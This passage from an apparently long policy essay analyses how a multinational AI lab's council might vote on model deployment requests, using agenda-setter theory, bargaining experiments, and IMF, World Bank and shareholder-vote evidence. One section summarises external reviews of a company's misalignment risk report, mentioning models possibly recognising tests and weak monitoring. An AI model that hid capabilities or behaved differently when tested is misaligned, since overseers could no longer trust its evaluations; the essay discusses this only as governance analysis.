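| No signal | 67% | 55% |
| The setter had paid | 73% | 86% |
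| Everything | 95% | 92.5% |

The signal improved the outcomes much more than it improved individual votes.

A lab could impose a similar burden by allowing management only a few requests a year. This burden would reveal ambitious requests, but it would also prevent modest ones. In the example with a fallback of 3, five members would approve a 5, but management would never request it because the two-step gain is smaller than the three-step burden.

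#### Endorsements

The other signal is an endorsement from someone voters trust who knows the details. In Lupia's model, the endorser says only which side of the status quo the proposal is on. Suppose the status quo is a hosted service at 5, which continues if a request fails, and a trusted evaluator reports that the new version would be riskier for members than the current one. The six members at 5 and below then know to vote no.

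Evidence from a real election supports the idea. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance reforms. In Lupia's exit poll, voters who knew where prominent groups stood but couldn't answer questions about the reforms' details voted much like similar voters who could. The poll can't rule out other differences between these two sets of voters.

For a new model, however, a report that gave only the direction of the change would be nearly useless. If the fallback is 0, every member already knows that any release is wider. Such a report wouldn't restrain management either, because a disguised 9 would get the same endorsement as an accurately described 5. Evaluators need to report the facts that decide votes, such as whether the filters would stop a determined user or whether the release would help an amateur make a pathogen. If the endorsement depends on those facts, management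 has a reason to change the release.

Lupia assumes a perfectly reliable endorser, but notes that real ones often aren't and that some have reasons to mislead. An evaluator's value to the council therefore depends on how much it knows and whom it relies on.

### Who writes the safety case

A safety case is a document arguing that a model is safe enough to use or release. AI companies generally write their own. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risks from its systems are low. The part on misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company also lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and includes Claude's own review of the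 assessment.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

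A council that asked only whether the risk was low would have been told yes, without learning that the main reason for that answer might not hold for the next, more capable model. This matters if a request covers future models. A council that read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had also judged that an earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

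METR looked at automated research again in the autumn, with much fuller access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A lab that applies stricter rules above a set danger level could face the same dispute over whether a model has crossed it.

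These cases show that someone who reads the full file can reach a less favourable view than someone who reads the public version. They don't show that Anthropic picked its evidence to mislead anyone, since it also had security and commercial reasons to withhold things. Withheld evidence also doesn't always matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that redacted information was unimportant to its conclusions except where noted. The reviews dealt with catastrophic risks, whereas a council would care about ordinary misuse and about which countries' companies benefit. None of the reviews led to a vote, so we don't know how governments would have used them.

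### Evaluators who work for the council

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff work on site and can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

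The right to redact can matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material.

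In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its unfavourable reviews suggest that these ties haven't kept it quiet, but the point about authority remains, because an evaluator that works by permission can lose that permission when its findings are most inconvenient.

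A multinational lab can avoid this problem because the council can write the evaluators' rights into the charter. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. By the same standard, management shouldn't choose the council's evaluators or control their budget. Because the member states jointly own the lab, commercial secrecy is a weak reason to keep evidence from them. The risk of leaks is a better reason, since nine delegations would handle the files and some members may have companies that compete with the lab. Cleared delegates could read the most sensitive parts in a secure room.

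> **Evidence for deployment requests.** The council shall appoint an evaluation team for [four] years and set its budget. Management may not dismiss the team or restrict its access to models, test results, records or staff. The team shall report to the council without redactions. Management may ask [the council's security officer] to remove dangerous details from the public version, which shall state whether any conclusion depends on the removed details. Each request shall list the other release designs the lab considered for the model and explain why management rejected them. A request reaches the council when the team confirms that it has the complete file, and the council may not vote until [30] days later.

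The team won't have time to study everything closely. Ali and colleagues find that when a head office has too little attention for several identical divisions, it does best to concentrate on some of them. Close scrutiny gets more of a division's proposals approved, which also encourages the division to look for better ones. A lab's programmes aren't identical, so the team should probably begin with those whose models could do the most harm. Requests from the other programmes would then deserve more suspicion or a lower limit on release scope.

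### Rejected options, review time and commitments

**Disclosure of rejected options** follows fairly naturally from Ali and colleagues' argument, though they don't study it. If evaluators can see that the lab tested a safer design that would have served nearly as many users, they can ask why management dropped it. The council could then refuse an acceptable request to get a better one. A list of rejected designs would help less if nobody could assess them. Management might also pad the list with designs it never took seriously, or avoid testing designs it would rather not explain. The evaluators should therefore compare the list with the lab's own test records.

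A **minimum review time** gives the evaluators time to understand what they are evaluating. If the extra weeks raised the chance of an informed vote from one in four to one in two, both sides' average gains in the eight-option example would double. Both would benefit from waiting as long as the delay reduced the release's value by less than half. For most models, a 30-day delay should reduce it by far less than that. The period should start only when the evaluators have the complete file, or management could use it up by sending documents late. An urgent security fix would need a shorter route, limited to changes that don't widen access.

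**Commitments by management** could help both sides even more. In the eight-option example, both sides do far better when the proposer must offer an option that is good for both whenever one exists. A promise isn't enough, because management would be tempted to break it once members trusted it. A lab could publish the test results a model must achieve before management may request each level of release, and have the evaluators check the model's results. Management could also rule out some options in advance, such as access for advertisers, leaving it fewer to cherry-pick from.

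The founders shouldn't let management write these commitments alone. Ali and colleagues show that, when scrutiny is weak, a proposer may do best with a promise that still allows some harmful proposals, provided they are few enough that an uninformed responder keeps approving.

For its part, the council can commit to refusing any request that its evaluators can't assess. If they have a one-in-four chance of making an informed assessment, this rule would raise the council's average gain only from 0.10 to about 0.13, and three requests in four would fail. But it would also give management a reason to help the evaluators understand every request, because management would lose any they couldn't assess. Without the rule, management does best when the evaluators understand about two requests in three, and would rather they learned no more. The evaluators would have to say what further evidence they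 needed, since otherwise they could block a release indefinitely by calling it unclear.

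## Correcting the forecast for how voters behave

Members may not vote as the forecast assumes, even when they know exactly what they are voting on. The pivotal member, at 4, gains nothing from a release at 8 compared with no release, yet the forecast depends on its yes vote. In laboratory experiments, people often reject offers that would leave them slightly better off, and setters often ask for less than they could get. In a recent study of language models, setters made the opposite mistake, repeatedly making offers that had no chance of passing.

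### The ultimatum game

In the simplest take-it-or-leave-it offer, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, and the proposer would offer as little as possible.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combines 75 results from 37 papers. Most participants were students, and the median sum to be divided was $10. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Experienced proposers offered somewhat less. Responders rejected fewer offers when the sums were larger. The share offered fell only slightly, by less than six percentage points between the smallest sum and the largest, which was worth about 18% of a country's annual output per person.

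Proposers seem more cautious than generous. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) point out in *Bargaining in Legislatures* that offers fall sharply in a version of the game where the other player can't refuse.

In the nine-member example, each extra step of release between 4 and 8 gives management one step and takes one from the pivotal member, so their combined gain over no release stays at eight steps. Management gets all eight at a release of 8, and the two split them equally at a release of 4. If the pivotal member received 40% of the gain, as in a typical ultimatum game, the release would be 4.8. Governments don't usually think of a release as a sum to divide, so this figure is only a rough indication of how large the correction could be.

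### Setters facing committees

*Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) tested Niskanen's theory in experiments with voting bodies. A setter with sole control of the agenda could bargain with the voters but could not impose its favourite of the options that could pass. On the nine-member council, such a bargain would put the release between 4 and 8.

Diermeier and Gailmard (2006), in *Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making*, used a procedure very close to the council's. A proposer made two voters a single offer on how to split a known sum among the three of them, and a majority decided. Each player had a fallback payment that everyone knew. A purely selfish proposer would win a majority by offering the voter with the lower fallback just over that amount. Participants treated their fallbacks as entitlements, and neither self-interest nor a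 simple taste for equality explained the results well. A government with guaranteed access for its universities might likewise feel that management owed it something more for its vote.

The newest experiment varies how hard it is to work out which player is in a weak position. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had groups of three students divide a prize by majority vote. Each player received a default payment if every proposal failed. Some games allowed one proposal and others allowed up to three, with a different player proposing each time.

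With one proposal, most proposers made an offer to just one partner, nearly always the one with the weaker fallback. In these offers, proposers kept 77% of the prize on average at Caltech and 70% at the University of California, Irvine.

With three proposals and a known order of proposers, theory predicts that the first proposer will almost always get everything. The last proposer would be in a strong position if the game got that far, so the second proposer would leave that player out. The last proposer should therefore accept even a share of zero in the first round. But participants who proposed first and made an offer to the theoretically weak partner kept only about half, and most of these offers were nearly equal splits. Given how the others voted, such offers were close to the best a proposer could make.

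This casts some doubt on the theory that management could capture all the lab's computing time in three votes. Two of the economists behind that theory, Ali and Bernheim, also worked on this experiment. The experiment is only an indirect test, because the right to propose passed from player to player, but the lab's members would have to reason backwards in much the same way as the players had to.

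A norm of loyalty could also stop management from playing members off against each other. Bottom, Eavey and Miller (1996), in *Getting to the Core*, studied groups with two agenda setters and two issues. Members wouldn't join a coalition if it meant voting against the interests of their earlier partners. In the three-member computing-time example, members A and B support the first step, and the second step requires B to turn against A. If B refused, management would be left with 1.8 of the 6 units.

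Adding a second drafter may not restrain the first. In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey, 1987), experiments with three-person committees suggested that duplicating a bureau isn't enough to produce real competition. This is another reason to doubt that rival drafts from management and a safety board would both move towards the median.

#### The order of votes

A setter may also control the order in which a group votes. Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a flying club that was deciding which aircraft to buy. *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* describes how they designed an agenda that led the club to choose the fleet they wanted. One success could have been luck, so they also ran laboratory experiments, published in 1978, which confirmed that an agenda can influence a committee's choice.

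Voters don't always punish a chair who sets the agenda for personal gain. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy), committees voted on a known series of proposals, and in some cases a chair chose the order. Chairs arranged the agenda in their own favour. Members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned other members' support more often than ordinary members did. A lab director who schedules several requests could gain in the same way, but a director with only one request has no order to choose.

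### What amendments change

Frechette and colleagues tested closed and open rules with groups of five students dividing $25. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposed a split, which needed three votes to pass. Under the closed rule, the group voted on the proposal immediately. Under the open rule, another randomly chosen member could either send it to a vote or offer an alternative. After a failed vote or an amendment, the sum shrank by 20%. Most groups played 15 games and received their winnings from four of them.

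| | Closed rule: predicted | Closed rule: actual | Open rule: predicted | Open rule: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next-highest share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |

The actual figures are averages for the proposals that passed. Proposers did better under the closed rule, as predicted, but under either rule they kept about half of what the theory allowed.

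An equal split would have given each member $5. In the first round of voting, members rejected every share below $4 and accepted nearly every share of $5 or more. They voted mostly on their own share and paid little attention to what others received. In the last five closed-rule games, about two-thirds of proposals gave two members nothing or almost nothing. On a council, similar behaviour would help the member whose vote management needs, but not the governments whose votes it does not need.

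In a second experiment, the groups played 25 closed-rule games, and a graduate student in each group secretly followed a computer's instructions to make increasingly greedy proposals. Offers close to the theoretical prediction won no votes from the partners whose support they needed. But a split of $15 for the proposer and $5 for each of two partners passed all three times it came up, and judging by how members voted, it would have passed about 98% of the time. None of the other students ever proposed it, so the proposers' caution explains part of the gap between theory and results.

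The students moved closer to the theoretical forecast as they learned. In the last three games, the average proposer asked for $12.05, and the amount was still rising. A director who stays for years may also move closer to the forecast.

### Vetoes and unanimity

With known preferences, a higher threshold should change what management requests without making requests fail more often. In experiments, it does both.

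*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) compares three-person committees with and without a member who could block any decision. After a failed proposal, the sum available shrank by 50% in urgent committees and by 5% in the others, according to *Essays on veto bargaining games*, a dissertation covering the experiment. In theory, every proposal should have passed at once. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide, and *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, adds that the difference was largest when delay cost little. Most of the extra delay came from other members failing to get their proposals past the veto player. Veto players were less willing to compromise than other members, and they took larger shares when they proposed, though smaller than the theory predicts.

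Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold such a veto. Management would have good reason to draft requests with U.S. preferences in mind. Requests that ignored those preferences would probably face long delays, especially if waiting would do the lab little harm.

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared majority rule with unanimity by having 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. The sum shrank by 10% after each failure. The theory predicts immediate agreement under both rules, with proposers keeping about 70% under majority rule and 40% under unanimity. Under majority rule, proposers who left one member out kept a little under 60%. Under unanimity, nearly all proposals were close to an equal split.

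In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) removed the fixed turns and let participants propose a split or agree to one at any moment. The 105 participants in Vienna bargained in groups of three over €30, which shrank by 10% every ten seconds.

| | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford: proposals that passed in the first round | 87% | 70% |
| Vienna: games that went beyond the first ten seconds | 25% | 46% |
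| Vienna: average share of the money lost to delay | 4% | 15% |

Unanimity would delay agreement even if each person voted as before, because it needs more yes votes. But the Oxford students also became tougher. When an offer was worth as much as they could expect from another round, they rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest this is because members who vote no under majority rule risk being left out of the next offer and getting nothing, which can't happen under unanimity.

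In Vienna, the proposer's advantage disappeared. The most common majority agreement was an equal split between two people, and when the split was unequal, the proposer usually got less than their partner. This supports the setter model's central idea, because proposers did well only when others couldn't make rival offers.

Group size may matter too. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that the follow-up compared groups of three and seven, but it reports the size effect only under majority rule. Since both accounts include the effect under majority rule, a nine-member council that votes by majority should expect more failures than the Oxford groups had.

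#### When members can talk

Participants in most of these experiments couldn't talk to one another, but council members certainly will. The effect of conversation seems to depend on the voting rule. The survey describes five-member majority committees whose members could exchange messages before a proposal. Members competed for a place in the winning coalition by telling the proposer how little they would accept. As a result, proposers took much more, and the outcomes came closer to what the theory predicts. In unanimity committees, members mostly discussed fairness in public, which made the splits more equal and reduced delay. But when every second of talk risked ending the game, unanimity led to longer conversations and more breakdowns.

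This competition applies best to computing time, because management can give one government more and another less. Every member gets the same release scope, so a government can't offer to accept a wider release for itself alone. Computing time and release scope can still affect each other if management trades computing time for votes. In another experiment in the survey, three-person groups chose a policy on a single line. When they also had money to divide, their proposals passed more easily and the policy moved away from where it settled without the money.

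### Language models as setter and voters

In the human experiments, setters usually made offers that had a good chance of passing, but Fuad Ali (2026) found in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* that language models often did not. In each game, one model played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One of them, the setter, chose a single final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

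In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight plans, and only one was better for everyone than the fallback. The representatives exchanged an opening offer and counteroffers before the setter made its final choice. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule, once showing the setter the others' messages and once not, so there were 24 final votes per rule.

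Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Those were the only two times the setter put the compromise to a vote, and the other representatives never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers under unanimity.

The second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played simpler games under unanimity. The setter's favourite plan always hurt one group. That group's representative could first ask for a plan by name, and in all 60 games of the final experiment it chose one that would benefit everyone. One game had these payoffs:

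| Plan | Setter's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups better off than the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Setter's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

Under the standard forecast, the setter's favourite would fail because the requesting group would lose nine points. The setter should therefore offer the other compromise, which gives its own group 57 points and leaves everyone better off. Instead, the setter offered its favourite, the requesting group voted no, and the setter's group got 41.

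The forecast went wrong because the setter didn't choose the best offer that could pass. The setter knew every payoff and had a reminder that it needed three yes votes, so neither a miscount nor a sensible gamble explains this failure. The voters behaved as the forecast assumes. In the final experiment, they approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the threatened group rejected all 83 that would have hurt it.

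Ali then tested the effect of showing the setter the last column of the table, which it could have worked out for itself. Two copies of the setter faced each game with the same request, payoffs and reminder, but only one saw the column. The number of games that ended in an agreement benefiting everyone rose from 6 of 60 without the column to 31 of 60 with it, an increase of about 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 59.

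Even 31 is close to chance, since two of the four plans benefited everyone and a setter choosing at random would have proposed one of them in about 30 games. A setter that always put the requested plan to a vote would have proposed one in all 60. The column also doesn't show that the model had learned to predict votes, because the model could have picked any plan marked with a 3.

Ali lists further limits. The payoffs were known, the list of plans was short, and the same model played all three roles in each study. The voters saw explicit comparisons of their own payoffs. He used only one model and only the unanimity rule to test how the extra column affected actual agreements, so its effect under majority rule, with private information or in open-ended negotiations is unknown. He also designed the later experiments in response to the earlier results. Stronger models were available when the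 study appeared, and they might have found the passable plan without help.

A lab whose staff use a language model to draft requests could copy the useful part with little effort. For each release option, the staff could list the members who would be better off than under the fallback, and check the list before choosing what to request.

### Adjusting the forecast

The most dependable correction is to assume the pivotal member gets a real gain, which moves the predicted release from the widest level that member would accept towards the level it likes best. The table applies this correction to the nine-member example with a fallback of 0. A quarter of the joint gain is close to what partners received in the one-proposal games at Caltech and Irvine, and 40% is the typical offer in ultimatum games.

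| Votes needed | Standard forecast | Pivotal member gets a quarter of the joint gain | Pivotal member gets 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Under simple majority, a reasonable forecast is therefore between 5 and 6, with 8 as the upper limit. This means hosted access for companies, and perhaps some wider groups, instead of licensed weights. The one-proposal figures are shares of a whole prize, including what partners would have received anyway, so the quarter may overstate the partners' gain.

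The correction matters only if management wants a lot. If management's ideal point is 6, its request already leaves the pivotal member a quarter of the joint gain, so management needn't change it unless that member insists on more.

The fallback also has less effect. In the standard forecast, raising it from 0 to 3 under simple majority cuts the release from 8 to 5. If the pivotal member gets a quarter of the joint gain, the same increase cuts the release from 6 to 4.5, and at 40%, only from 4.8 to 4.2. A good fallback still restrains management, but founders should expect a smaller effect than the standard forecast predicts, particularly if members come to see the fallback as an entitlement.

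Failed votes should be more common than in the standard forecast, especially under unanimity or when one member has a veto. The Oxford figures are a possible starting point, with about one vote in eight failing under majority rule and three in ten under unanimity. A small council that consults before voting should have fewer failures, since conversation reduced delay under unanimity.

Management's exclusive right to draft still gives it an advantage, and a right to amend still reduces that advantage. Most people vote largely in their own interest. In one experiment in the survey, about 90% of votes followed the rule of accepting any share at least as good as what the voter could expect from further bargaining. But people respond somewhat differently to a fallback fixed in advance than to the prospect of further bargaining. Breitmoser and Tan (2017), in *Why should majority voting be unfair?*,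 compared one-shot games with repeated ones, and the survey reports that behaviour differed substantially even though a purely selfish player should have treated the two alike.

### Delegates acting under instructions

A delegate to the council spends a government's resources and may have to follow a ministry's instructions. This could move the release in either direction.

Expert advice should bring the vote closer to the standard forecast. Caltech students, who tend to have stronger mathematical skills, exploited weak partners more successfully than Irvine students did, and a ministry can hire people to do the calculations. Officials who only compare a request with the fallback may also be less likely to reject it for seeming unfair. The language models in Ali's experiments voted this way, approving even very unequal offers as long as their own group gained.

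Instructions written in advance could have the opposite effect. In some ultimatum games, responders had to name the lowest offer they would accept before seeing the actual offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that these responders were less willing to accept offers, and that proposers offered more. A delegate instructed to accept "nothing wider than 5" is in a similar position and may have to reject a 5.5 that the minister would have approved. Several such limits could cause the deadlock under unanimity that Miettinen and Vanberg modelled.

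Most experiments also regrouped or relabelled participants between games so that nobody could build a reputation. Governments will deal with the same management for years, which gives them more reason to hold out than these participants had.

Frechette and colleagues were unsure how professional politicians would behave in their experiment, because politicians should understand the strategy better than students but may react to unfair offers in the same way. Frechette and colleagues also note that parties in coalition governments share out ministerial posts more evenly than the bargaining theory predicts, although other explanations are possible. For a particular council, it would help to know how much discretion each delegate has and whether the delegate can call the capital before the vote.

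## Reading the voting record

Once a lab has run for a few years, a reviewer can compare these forecasts with what the council did. The obvious place to start is the share of requests that the council approved. It will probably be high, and by itself it reveals very little, because at least three different situations produce a near-perfect approval rate:

- **Management dominates.** It asks for the widest release that can scrape through, and most members would have preferred something narrower.
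- **Management anticipates objections.** It softens or drops whatever the members would resist, so the council influences releases before it votes.
- **Everyone agrees.** Management and the members want about the same thing, and nobody has to give way.

The nine-member example can produce all three. With a fallback of 0, a management that wants a 9 gets an 8 if it needs five votes and a 2 if it needs all nine. A management that wants a 2 gets a 2 under either rule. The approval rate is 100% every time, and in the last two cases the votes are also identical, at nine to none.

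Management anticipates objections in the first case too, since it requests an 8 when it would like a 9. But the council lowers the request by one step in that case, compared with seven under unanimity. A reviewer therefore has to estimate how far the council moves requests, which requires knowing what management would have asked for if it had been free to choose.

Counting defeats doesn't help much either. Requests mostly fail because management misjudged the votes or took a risk, so a record without defeats may only mean that the director is good at predicting votes.

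### The IMF and World Bank boards

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have worked roughly this way since the 1940s. Management brings loans and policies to a board of executive directors, who represent the member states and have weighted votes. At the IMF, the managing director runs the staff and chairs the board. The World Bank's board has 25 directors for 189 countries and must approve every project the Bank funds, according to Devex.

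Both boards rarely take formal votes, as Forethought notes, and try to reach consensus instead, so it is hard to give a meaningful rejection rate for either. Management can rework or hold back a proposal that has too little support, in which case no defeat appears in the record. Even so, two World Bank directors wrote in The Japan Times (2024) that divisions between richer and poorer countries had threatened to weaken the organisation since it began a round of reforms in late 2022.

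Without votes to count, reviewers have to rely on documents, interviews and surveys. The IMF's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office (2008), found in its first full study of the Fund's governance that the board mostly reacted to what management put before it. In 2006, for example, management designed the IMF's new medium-term strategy, and the board mainly reviewed and approved it.

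The board had even less influence during financial crises. A small group of senior officials, often from the G7 countries, worked out a rescue with management in conference calls and private meetings, and rarely kept official minutes. The board received the package once this group had reached a tentative agreement. The evaluators thought this was a large part of why the IMF could act so quickly, but it left most member states out until there was a package to approve.

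Some directors also kept their objections to themselves. In the evaluators' survey, 36% of board members said they could "rarely" or "only on some issues" criticise staff and management without fear of repercussions. Among directors from low-income countries, the figure was 67%. A yes vote from a government that expects to need a loan is weak evidence that it agrees, as it would be from a government that depends on a lab for computing time.

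Ten years later, *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams, 2018) examined what had changed. More than half of the board members who answered its survey were dissatisfied with the board's influence over policy and believed that management's views generally prevailed. In interviews, some directors attributed this to management's control of the agenda, the staff and the flow of information. Several described trouble adding items to the agenda, although the rules entitle any director to do so.

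Only 59 people answered that survey, a response rate of 29%, and dissatisfied directors may have been keener to reply. By contrast, 90% of the senior staff who responded said they consulted directors early, and three-quarters said they took the board's feedback into account at least to some extent. Neither group was impartial, because each was assessing its own work or influence.

Kim and colleagues also found evidence of anticipation. Directors told them that the board reaches consensus "in the shadow of voting power". Management needs a majority, so its proposals are likely to suit the largest shareholders. If so, two of the three stories are true at once, because management softens its drafts for the countries with the most votes and can largely ignore the rest. A reviewer who finds that objections changed a draft should also check who raised them.

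Much of this happens before the formal meeting. Informal sessions took up 15% of the IMF board's time in the 2008 evaluation and averaged 35% between 2010 and 2017. Directors welcomed the change because it let them comment while proposals were still taking shape. But it also moves the decisive conversations into meetings that may not be properly recorded. After complaints about how the IMF had handled its loan to Greece, the board agreed to keep transcripts of informal meetings indefinitely.

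When the IMF board approved a loan to Greece in May 2010, it also approved a change to the lending rules, but the record shows only the loan. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the board approved exceptionally large financing without first asking Greece to restructure its debt, even though the debt was not deemed sustainable with high probability. The IMF's rules would normally have prohibited this, so management added an exception for cases that threatened the wider financial system. A policy brief from the Peterson Institute (2016) criticises management for not telling the board about the exception in advance.

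Even the account of what directors said can come from the setter. At the IMF, the chair issues a "summing up" of each discussion, using code words such as "several", "many" and "most" to show how much support each view had. In 2008, more than four-fifths of board members said these summaries were sometimes or often vague or contradictory. By 2018 the figure had fallen to 46% of those who replied, but some directors still called the process a "black box" and felt that the department acting as the board's secretariat mainly served management.

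At the World Bank, a reviewer would have to check which decisions still reach the board. In July 2017, staff proposed letting management take over some project reviews and approvals in multi-phase programmes. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank board oversight mechanisms derailed* (2017) criticises the plan. Such delegation changes what an approval rate measures, because the rate no longer includes the routine cases.

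Funding also affects how much management has to anticipate its members' wishes. The World Bank raises funds by selling bonds to private investors, and this has made its management more independent of the main shareholders, according to *Borrower Government influence on World Bank Loan Conditions* (2021). If a lab came to rely on hosting fees, its management could also become more independent, and a reviewer might then see it make fewer concessions to the council from one year to the next.

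### Narrow wins in company votes

Shareholder votes allow a sharper test, because there are thousands of them and each produces a percentage in favor. A company's managers often need shareholders' approval to issue shares or adopt a bonus plan. The managers write the proposal, and the shareholders accept or reject it.

Managers decide what to propose, so they should win far more often than they lose. But they have to send out the text weeks before the vote, when they can't predict support to within a percentage point. Some proposals they expect to get 52% should therefore end up with 49%. If nobody interferes after that, results just below 50% should be nearly as common as results just above it.

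Listokin (2007), in *Management Always Wins the Close Ones*, looked for a break in the results at the approval threshold, using 12,917 votes on management proposals at American companies between 1997 and 2004. Among proposals that needed a simple majority of the votes cast, 100 received between 50% and 53%, and only 15 received between 47% and 50%. He estimated the expected split by extending downwards the pattern of results between 53% and 70%, where management had won comfortably. The probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below one in a billion.

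Babenko, Choi and Sen (2022), in *Management (of) Proposals*, repeated the exercise with 26,981 proposals from 2003 to 2015, leaving out routine items such as the election of directors. Shareholders passed 97.0% of them. About 3.5 times as many proposals fell just above the passing line as just below it. By comparing the results with a smooth curve, the researchers estimate that managers changed the outcome of about 65% of the proposals that were heading for a narrow defeat. Few votes are that close, so the 65% applies to a small number of proposals.

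Managers seem to have this control partly because they can usually see the votes as they arrive, while their opponents can't. When they see that they are narrowly behind, they can send out more material and telephone shareholders who haven't voted, at the company's expense. The break at the passing line was sharper at companies that had filed extra campaign material after their first mailing.

Managers can also put off the vote. Jarden Corporation held its annual meeting on 28 May 2009 but postponed the vote on a new staff share plan until 4 June, when the plan passed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Babenko and colleagues found that the break was about twice as large when the ballot also asked shareholders to allow an adjournment. In an earlier case, the managers of Peerless Systems adjourned a vote they were about to lose, lobbied the shareholders likely to support them, and won. A Delaware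 court held that this breached their duty to shareholders unless they had a compelling justification.

Managers withdrew 7.8% of their proposals, but nearly half of these were an empty agenda item called "Other Business", so withdrawals explain less than one might expect. Listokin also considers whether vote counters, who usually work for management, throw out more opposing ballots on technicalities, but his only direct evidence is a few court cases. In the published version of his paper, Listokin (2008) concludes that managers at some point learn accurately how the vote is going and act on it.

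Listokin found no link between the problem and the quality of a company's governance, whereas Babenko and colleagues found a larger break at companies with less independent boards and fewer institutional investors. Their later study covers about twice as many proposals. It also avoids a complication in Listokin's data, most of which predate a 2003 rule change that stopped brokers from casting their clients' unused votes on many pay plans.

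When a management proposal narrowly failed, the company's shares rose by an abnormal 5.3% on average, and when one passed they dipped slightly. These price changes suggest that the late push doesn't help the company by letting managers act on better knowledge than shareholders have.

#### What carries over to a council of nine

A reviewer can't simply repeat this test on a lab, because a lab may have too few close votes. A lab that makes four requests a year might need several years to produce five. If five-to-four wins and four-to-five defeats were equally likely, five narrow wins in a row would still happen by luck one time in 32.

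A bigger difficulty is that the setter model predicts narrow wins even without interference, because a director can tailor a request to win the fifth vote. Nobody can tailor a proposal that precisely to thousands of shareholders, which is why the break at 50% is so suspicious in shareholder votes.

A reviewer should still examine the period between the circulation of a request and the vote to see whether the date of the vote moved, who moved it, which governments changed their position and what management had promised them. The charter can remove the simplest trick by fixing the date when the request goes out and letting only the council change it.

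### Roll rates

Political scientists who study legislatures often calculate roll rates. A member is "rolled" when it votes against a measure that passes, and its roll rate is the share of votes in which this happens. If the nine-member council approves ten requests for an 8, the four most cautious members each have a roll rate of 100% and the other five have 0%. If management needed eight votes and requested a 4 each time, only the member at 1 would be rolled.

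Roll rates improve on the approval rate because they show whether the same governments keep losing. But they compare each request only with the fallback, so the members at 4 and 5 both have a roll rate of 0%, even though they would much rather have had a 4 than an 8.

Proposals that never reach a vote don't count. If management uses gatekeeping to block a cut that all nine members want, nobody is rolled, even though every member loses.

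A low roll rate can also mean that a member has given up. A government that has lost six votes in a row may decide that a seventh protest isn't worth the bad feeling. Its roll rate then falls even though it has lost its influence. Roll rates can't be calculated for a board that decides by consensus, as the IMF's does. A lab's charter should therefore require a recorded vote on every request, even when everyone seems to agree.

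### What the lab should log

Most of the missing information is easy to collect at the time and very hard to reconstruct later. For each request, the lab should log:

- the first complete draft and every later change, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever asked for it
- any change the request would make to the lab's standing rules
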